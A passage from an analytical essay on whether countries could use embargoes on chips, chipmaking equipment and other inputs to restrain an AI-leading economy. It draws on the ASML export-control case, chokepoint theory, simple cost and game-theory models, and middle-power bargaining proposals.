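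The two governments agreed in January 2023 to limit sales to China, and Dutch controls followed in June. But in September the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping for several more months. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. After the Americans complained, the Dutch revoked licences for the more advanced models in January 2024.

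The supplier sold as much as it could until a stronger country stopped it, which is much what the example predicts. The officials told Dylan that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. Washington could have extended its own rules to foreign machines that use American technology, and one official called this option a "pistol on the table".

If the United States were the target, it would use its control over technology its allies need to break up the embargo. ASML's EUV light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego, and its machines depend on chips designed with American software. A lasting embargo on chipmaking goods therefore seems much more likely against China than against the United States, which is more vulnerable to China cutting off metals and magnets. This is a judgement, and it assumes that American allies remain as dependent on American technology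 as they are now. Even under an embargo led by Washington, some goods would get through via third countries, as they did under the sanctions on Russia.

### When control of an input gives real power

Research on economic coercion helps explain why the Dutch had so little influence despite ASML's monopoly. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks concentrate power in their hubs. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can observe what others do (the "panopticon effect") or deny them access (the "chokepoint effect"), as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger developed a theory of how dominant countries coerce others by controlling the supply of key inputs, according to *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026).

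A supplier's threat to cut off a country is only as strong as the loss that country would still suffer after switching to its next-best source. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) finds that the trade balance between two countries explains almost none of the difference in power between them.

Suppose that buyers can switch between different suppliers' versions of an input with an elasticity of substitution of 2. If an embargo removes suppliers with a share *s* of the market, the effective cost of the input rises by a factor of

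1 / (1 − s)

Losing half of the supply doubles the cost, losing 90% raises it tenfold, and losing 99% raises it a hundredfold. Most of an embargo's power therefore comes from controlling the last few percent of the supply.

An automated economy might tolerate a very large increase in the price of imported parts. In the earlier example of a country that imports 1% of its equipment by cost, growth remains explosive until those parts cost about ninety times as much. A single defector with a tenth of the world's supply would limit the increase to tenfold, undoing most of the embargo, if it could expand production as fast as the leader's demand grew.

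Threats also weaken with use, because they give the target a reason to find substitutes. Some American officials hesitated to extend US rules to foreign machines because they worried that allies would "design out" American parts, but Dylan found that they held back mainly because they valued alliances. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Dylan concludes that a smaller country has real leverage only under three conditions: the larger power cannot easily replace the input, it would lose more from a cutoff than the smaller country would, and the smaller country can withstand retaliation for long enough. Only the first clearly held in ASML's case. But this conclusion rests on one negotiation, reconstructed from interviews, and the Netherlands had no reason to fear for its survival. A government with reason to fear for its survival might accept far more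 risk.

### An early embargo or a late one

An embargo does the most damage before a leader has built its own supply chain. In Sytsma's simulations of two blocs, denial was also more effective when it started sooner. But countries that impose an embargo early give up trade before they know whether the leader is a threat.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a one-half chance that the leader will turn out to be a threat, and expects to know for certain in three years. An embargo lowers the rival's payoff by 3, but if the leader is a threat, each year of delay raises it by 2. An unprepared leader would need five years to replace the missing imports, so if it is a threat, the delay is worth 10 to the rival.

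| | Value of an embargo now | Value of waiting three years to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Leader does not prepare | 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 | 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5 |
| Leader starts to prepare | 2 | 0 |

The rival does best to wait if the leader does nothing. But if the leader spends the three years building replacements and stockpiling a year's supply, an embargo at that point would delay it by only one year. The rival would gain 2 from the delay and lose 3 from imposing the embargo, so it would no longer impose one. The rival should therefore act as soon as it sees the preparations begin, which means the leader may provoke an embargo by preparing for one.

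Chinese companies also bought as many of the Dutch machines as they could while sales were still legal, and Washington had the licences revoked soon after it noticed. Several former officials told Dylan that the United States should have moved faster.

Preparations for an embargo are hardest to hide for the imports that take longest to replace. A year's supply of gallium or dysprosium is small and cheap, so a government could probably stockpile it without attracting much notice. But a chip plant takes years to build and needs foreign equipment, so suppliers would know about it from the beginning.

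Early decoupling could make the leader less secure in other ways. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, argues in *Free trade for a safer world* that countries can deter one another economically only if their economies are closely connected. If a rival can no longer threaten the leader's imports, it may turn to military threats. The leader also gives up its own economic threats, including the threat to stop trading, which Davidson expects it to use in bargaining.

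Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, doubts that even the United States or China could be fully self-sufficient in AI, because their supply chains are so interconnected. This is reasonable for the present, but a country with AGI might be able to build much more of the supply chain at home than either can today.

### Proposals for smaller powers

Several analysts want "middle powers", such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, to use their place in the chip supply chain to influence the countries that lead in AI. Chatham House recommends that they specialise until they become indispensable in one part of the chain, citing ASML as an example. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises them to build bargaining power in physical and industrial AI and to avoid both autarky and confrontation.

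Davidson proposes a tougher bargain in an essay for Forethought. Middle powers would keep sending chips to the United States in return for access to its best AI on the same commercial terms that American companies get. If the US refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. To guarantee the deal, allies might later demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the US cut them off. They would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to help the US crush other countries.

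The threat is meant to preserve trade, but carrying it out would be worse for the United States than an ordinary embargo because its main rival would receive the chips. Davidson admits that the idea is far outside what governments would currently consider. The threat also weakens over time, since middle powers have less to bargain with as the United States pulls ahead.

In other proposals, a coalition of middle powers would try to stop the development of superintelligence. It could begin with export controls and escalate to sanctions and a complete embargo. According to Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a plan from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, even includes threats to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht credits the organisations with honesty about what stopping superintelligence would take, but sees no way that the US government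 would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

#### Dependence, retaliation and war

By the time middle powers wanted to impose an embargo, their companies and governments might already depend on the leader's AI. The Fable 5 order showed that Washington can cut off access to American AI within hours. A middle power could avoid this risk by keeping American AI out, but Leicht argues that this would also reduce its leverage. With worse AI, its firms would become less competitive and need protection in more and more industries, until the country made little that the leader wanted to buy. Leicht bases this argument on historical analogy, without data on AI.

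The argument is weaker for a country with a true monopoly. The leader would still want Dutch lithography machines even if Dutch offices used second-rate AI. A country like the Netherlands would worry more about retaliation through finance or defence, where the United States has many ways to hurt an ally.

The worst possible outcome is war. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that countries that fall behind in AI may attack the leader once they realise that waiting will weaken their position. It adds that middle powers mostly cannot restrain a superpower by themselves, so they may ally with one and hope that it treats them well. The paper bases these scenarios on reasoning and does not test them against data. Davidson also lists a higher risk of war as one disadvantage of strengthening middle powers.

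The target of an embargo might start a war. The American oil embargo of 1941 was one reason Japan decided to attack the United States while it still had fuel. An AI leader running out of an essential import could face a similar choice, especially if the factories that made the import were close to it, as Taiwan's are to China.

### Whether one permissive country is enough

If most countries banned full automation, explosive growth might still happen in one that allowed it, and as Binder puts it, "Someone would say yes." A pact between Washington and Beijing to stop would not be enough, because any third country could still buy robots and AI abroad or build its own unless the two powers prevented it. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output, so countries that kept the ban would feel more pressure each year to abandon it.

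Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Blocking it would generally take lasting global coordination, and they expect such coordination to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons.

Trade penalties on the permissive country might change this conclusion, but only if they slow its growth. Even if they cut its output by two-thirds, growing 30% a year would let it overtake, in about four and a half years, an otherwise identical country growing 2% a year, so a patient government might accept the penalties.

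A ban on chips, robots and the machines that make them would be more effective, particularly against a small country, which would have to import its first robots and AI hardware. If the few countries that make these refused to supply it, it would gain little from permitting automation. An effective ban would therefore require cooperation from only those few countries.

Penalties would be much less effective if the permissive country were the United States or China. Each makes many of the essential goods itself and could eventually learn to make the others, so penalties would probably only delay it. The coalition meant to enforce the ban would also be missing that country.

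The ban would have to last, too, and it would get harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that, in computer vision, better software halves the computing needed for a given result every nine months. If that pace applied to AGI and continued, a country could train the same system with about a hundredth of the computing after five years. It would still need many chips to run a large digital workforce, and controls could limit those for longer. Trade penalties seem to mean that fewer countries must cooperate, but that they must still do so indefinitely. This is a judgement, since neither work models such penalties.

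### War games, forecasts and expert surveys

None of the works discussed here uses a war game, forecasting exercise or expert survey to test an embargo against a fast-growing AI leader. The nearest expert evidence concerns sanctions on China in a crisis over Taiwan. Inkstick's *How effective is US strategic deterrence* summarises a discussion of whether other countries would refuse to join American sanctions, followed by comments from five experts. One of them, Shreya Lad of the Stimson Center, considers it a key weakness that the United States and its allies view trade restrictions differently. Her comment supports doubts about whether a coalition would hold, but it does not measure how likely one is to fail, and the discussion was not about AI.

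Sytsma's simulations estimate how denial might affect a leader, but they assume the coalition cooperates. A war game could test that assumption by assigning the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to separate players, letting the leader offer them more each round, and recording which one sold first.
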